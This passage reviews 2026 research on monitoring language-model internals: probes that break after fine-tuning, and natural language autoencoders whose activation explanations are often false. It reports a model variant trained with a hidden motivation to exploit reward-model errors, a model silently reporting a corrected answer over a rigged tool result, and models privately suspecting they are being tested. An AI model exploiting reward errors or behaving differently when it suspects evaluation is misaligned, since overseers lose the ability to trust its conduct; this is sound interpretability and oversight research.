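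These probes held up better than ordinary ones after updates, and even worked on entirely different models. On average, a probe moved from one model to another kept at least 85% of the amount by which its AUROC exceeded chance. But some transfers did worse. On one set of trivia questions, AUROC was 0.891 for probes used on their own model and 0.725 for probes moved from another. Bakker and Louizos also found that a transfer can fail even when a new probe would easily detect the property. Using angles removes the effect of rotating or rescaling all the examples together, but models can also arrange the examples differently relative to one another.

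The weekly number of flags at the hospital fell from forty to five. Judging by Duan's results, the July fine-tuning is a much more likely cause than the June quantization, and probes for personal data are among the kind that break most often. But this only gives the privacy officer a reason to suspect the monitor. To find out whether the monitor is at fault, she needs to change the model while keeping the conversations the same.

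If the supplier kept the March model, she can run August's conversations through it and apply the old probe and threshold. If the old monitor flags about forty a week, the updates caused the drop. If it also flags about five, the conversations have changed, at least in ways the March monitor could detect. She can also run March's labeled conversations through the current model and compare the detection and false-positive rates with those from March.

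For this second test, she also needs stored, labelled conversations that contain personal data, and she has to rerun them after each update. With harmless conversations alone, she could detect a fall in all the scores, because the false-positive rate would drop below its 1% target. But if fine-tuning lowered the scores only of conversations that contain personal data, the false-positive rate would stay at 1% while the monitor missed most of those conversations.

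## Written descriptions of activations and what they depend on

A probe gives the hospital's privacy officer a score for one property that someone chose in advance. A tool that describes activations in English could also alert her to things nobody thought to look for. But a language model writes these descriptions, so a fluent sentence may reflect the subject model's activations, the input text, or the writing model's own knowledge and habits.

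### Answers that don't need the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether written descriptions of a model's activations contain privileged information, meaning information that people can get from the activations but not by prompting the model. They tested two tools that use a language model, called the verbalizer, to put activations into words. Patchscopes inserts one activation into the verbalizer's processing and needs no training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about all the activations in a layer.

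In a standard benchmark, the subject model reads a text about a country, such as the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues also gave a language model the text and the question without the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the text alone gave 64% correct answers on average over six kinds of fact. LIT also reached 64%, and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral 8B, the text alone did best, at 68%.

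In another experiment, a model was trained to recover the input text from the activations. On average, Llama answered as accurately from the recovered texts as LIT did from the activations. A verbalizer could therefore succeed on this benchmark by recovering the input text and answering from general knowledge.

A better test needs a subject model that has information the verbalizer lacks. Li and colleagues fine-tuned subject models on biographies of invented people and asked verbalizers for facts such as each person's country. In one version, the facts suited the names, so a reader could often guess them from the names. The researchers shuffled the facts among the people in a second version and made up the facts too in a third.

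| Biographies | Country correct with LIT | Country correct from text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Facts suit the names | 72% | 36% |
| Facts shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Facts invented | 0% | 0% |

When the verbalizers received activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, they produced the original facts more often than the shuffled ones. Their answers were apparently guesses based on the names. Activation Oracles did only somewhat better, reaching about 14% on a similar test.

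Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on the invented facts. LIT answered correctly 24% of the time on average when the subject model had also learned the facts, and 27% of the time when only the verbalizer had. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. But if the verbalizer had been extracting the facts from the activations, it should have been less accurate with a subject model that had never learned them.

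### How a natural language autoencoder works

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, need no questions or known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) scores an explanation by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

1. The verbalizer is a copy of the subject model. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one token's embedding, and it writes an explanation of a few short passages.
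2. The reconstructor is a copy of the subject model's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads only the explanation and computes a reconstructed activation ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance between h and ĥ small.

All activations are first scaled to a length of 1. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). An explanation that leads to the reconstruction (0.8, 0.6) has an error of 0.08, and one that leads to (1, 0) has an error of 0.8. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like the one with the smaller error. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations to predict the activations better.

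The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is the same idea as explained variance for sparse autoencoders:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation.

Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never encountered an activation in place of a word. Training begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicts the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raises to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start.

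Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the reconstruction objective doesn't require an explanation to be readable or to relate to what the activation means.

### What Anthropic found with it

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case it answered in Russian, and the autoencoder's explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

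In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. Attribution graphs, which estimate how internal features affect an output, supported this.

Anthropic also tested the autoencoder on the Claude Haiku 3.5 variant that puts chocolate into every recipe. This model had learned from fake research about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and its hidden motivation was to exploit those errors. An automated auditor with the autoencoder discovered this motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

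The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the model with the secret, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their training drew that knowledge out. An explanation produced this way is enough for an auditor who only wants to learn what the model knows, but given the results of Li and colleagues, it doesn't show that the activation contained the secret. Researchers could check by giving activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the same verbalizer. If it still mentioned reward models, that knowledge would be coming from the verbalizer.

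Anthropic's most important use of the tool is to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, explanations showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, though Claude never expressed it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% for real conversations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations often contain false claims about the text, and that the verbalizer may infer things the activation doesn't contain. They therefore read explanations for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at neighboring tokens. Each autoencoder reads one layer, and the choice of layer affects the explanations. Those from autoencoders trained at a later layer of the Haiku variant never mentioned reward models. The verbalizer also generates about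 500 tokens for every activation, which takes too much compute for routine monitoring.

### Changing the warm start

Some of what the verbalizer writes may come from Claude's guesses. In July 2026, Zhang and Turner changed the guesses to find out how much, keeping the same subject model, Qwen2.5-7B. They gave one autoencoder the usual warm start and trained another on deliberately implausible guesses. They then used a language model to judge how many of the claims in each autoencoder's explanations were plausible. Denamganaï (2026) reports their results in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*.

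| Guesses in the warm start | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Implausible | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. A user could hardly have told from the FVE which one to avoid. Reinforcement learning made the implausible explanations slightly better and the usual ones considerably worse, so rewarding good reconstruction doesn't seem to strongly favor true explanations.

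This experiment is the counterpart of randomizing the subject model. Zhang and Turner kept the subject model fixed and changed how the verbalizer had learned to write, so every true statement about the subject model stayed true. Two good verbalizers might still produce descriptions containing different facts, but the share of plausible claims shouldn't differ tenfold between them.

The low figures may partly reflect the small model. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. The text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the claims for Qwen2.5-7B and about 76% for the two largest models.

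Denamganaï also cites work by Anurin that swapped parts between models. One model's reconstructor could use explanations written by another model's verbalizer, but reconstruction quality fell by an amount equal to about 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Anurin concludes that much of the reconstruction quality comes from common-sense summaries of the prompt, which would be much the same for any model that read it.

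### The test on a random subject model

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have tried natural language autoencoders on a subject model with random weights. The closest study is *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which applies existing verbalizers to fine-tuned models that hint at a secret word.

 

The copies of each model received the same user message, so a verbalizer that only summarized the message couldn't have told them apart.

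A subject model with random weights would provide a useful baseline. It doesn't plan rhymes or suspect that it is being tested, so any explanation that mentioned a plan or a suspicion would be false. If such claims were nearly as common for the random model as for the trained one, they would be poor evidence about the trained one. Claims about the text could still be true, because random networks pass on information about their input. Researchers would have to start the verbalizer from a trained model, since a copy of the random one can't write. Because of this warm start, the verbalizer would probably write fluently about plans whether or not the subject model had any.

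Some evidence suggests that verbalizers do read the activation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines activations from the given words of an analogy so that the result should represent the missing word. In cases where the third word's activation alone never led the verbalizer to name the missing word, the combination did so in 77 to 82% of explanations. The verbalizer couldn't have done this just by repeating the given words.

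### Identifying an activation and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, published in October 2026, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that good reconstruction shows only that an explanation picks out the right activation. Suppose an explanation links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. Someone could then delete the claim about bad news, or replace it with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as far as the edit changed the reconstruction.

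Researchers can find out which claim is true only by changing the activation and seeing what the model does. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a model that names the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run experiments of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the words about rabbits to words about mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference Δ to the model's activation:

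h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

When the strength α was high enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and the added vector may simply have promoted words about mice.

Another experiment avoids that problem. The user asked the model for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the activation. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation had captured the model's belief about the reward. They also found that the model's behavior on this prompt was brittle and didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's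 public interface.

Šekrst and Geld reply that the support comes from the steering, not from the reconstruction score. They add that the model may have responded to the vector as it would to being told in a prompt that even numbers were penalized. This seems right, and it suggests a further control in which researchers make the same edit to an explanation they know to be false. If the resulting vector steered the model equally well, successful steering wouldn't confirm the original explanation.

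Anthropic's other safeguard is to confirm findings by independent methods, as it did with the faulty training examples. Šekrst and Geld object that independent confirmation is hardest where it matters most, because nobody can observe whether a model believes it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get around this by making prompts more realistic and by steering the model toward or away from suspicion. The measured suspicion generally changed as they predicted, but an internal signal for artificial-looking prompts might have changed in the same way. The autoencoder also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations, so it may respond to evaluation as a topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

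### True and false descriptions

Denamganaï tested whether a reconstructor can identify a true description. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into an activation, and each comparison selected the description whose activation was closest to the real one. The verbalizer's own explanation was selected in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. It was selected in only 60.2% of comparisons (chance is 50%) with versions of itself that contained one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". The single false claim increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

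These results fit the argument that the score rewards identification. But Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's own explanation is true. This is doubtful because Lek and colleagues found many false claims for the same subject model, and if the original claim was also false, neither version should have won.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that only about 2% of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses many claims that matter.

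Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial texts whose content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. For example, a verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever a story contained a lamp, and its reconstructor would learn to decode "mirror" as "lamp". The full-sized autoencoders show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly.

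False explanations can still be useful. Lek and colleagues give the example of a text about Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but gave three invented names. Given only the explanations, a language model picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues repeated Anthropic's training on three open models, the explanations became more informative but also contained more false claims and writing faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant.

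### Proposed remedies

Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to give a single answer. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and an explanation correctly narrows it to the first two. The best single guess still has the same average squared error as it would without the explanation, so training doesn't reward including this information.

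An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can use the explanation to determine which is correct. Its explanations were about as useful as the earlier method's and contained fewer false or unsupported claims.

| Subject model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard training | With Flow-NLA |
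|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most claims still lack support, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't guarantee truth either. Denamganaï proposes rewarding explanations directly for distinguishing true descriptions from similar false ones. This would require knowing which descriptions are true, and nobody knows that for claims about a model's plans.

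Dingeto proposes changing the subject model instead. During training, small added classifiers must predict chosen facts about the text from the model's activations, which keeps those facts easy for probes to read. A separate probe can then check the verbalizer's claims. On Pythia-160M, such a probe distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. But the method covers only facts chosen in advance, and a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning erode the benefit. The method also doesn't show whether the model uses the facts it stores.

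Šekrst and Geld suggest testing a claim about what an activation does by editing the claim and running both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. Until that steering test is done, they would list the claim separately as a hypothesis. They would also report how often the verbalizer's checkable claims are false, as a minimum estimate of how often the uncheckable ones are. Figures from Lek and colleagues would put that minimum between 76 and 93% for the four autoencoders that Anthropic released.
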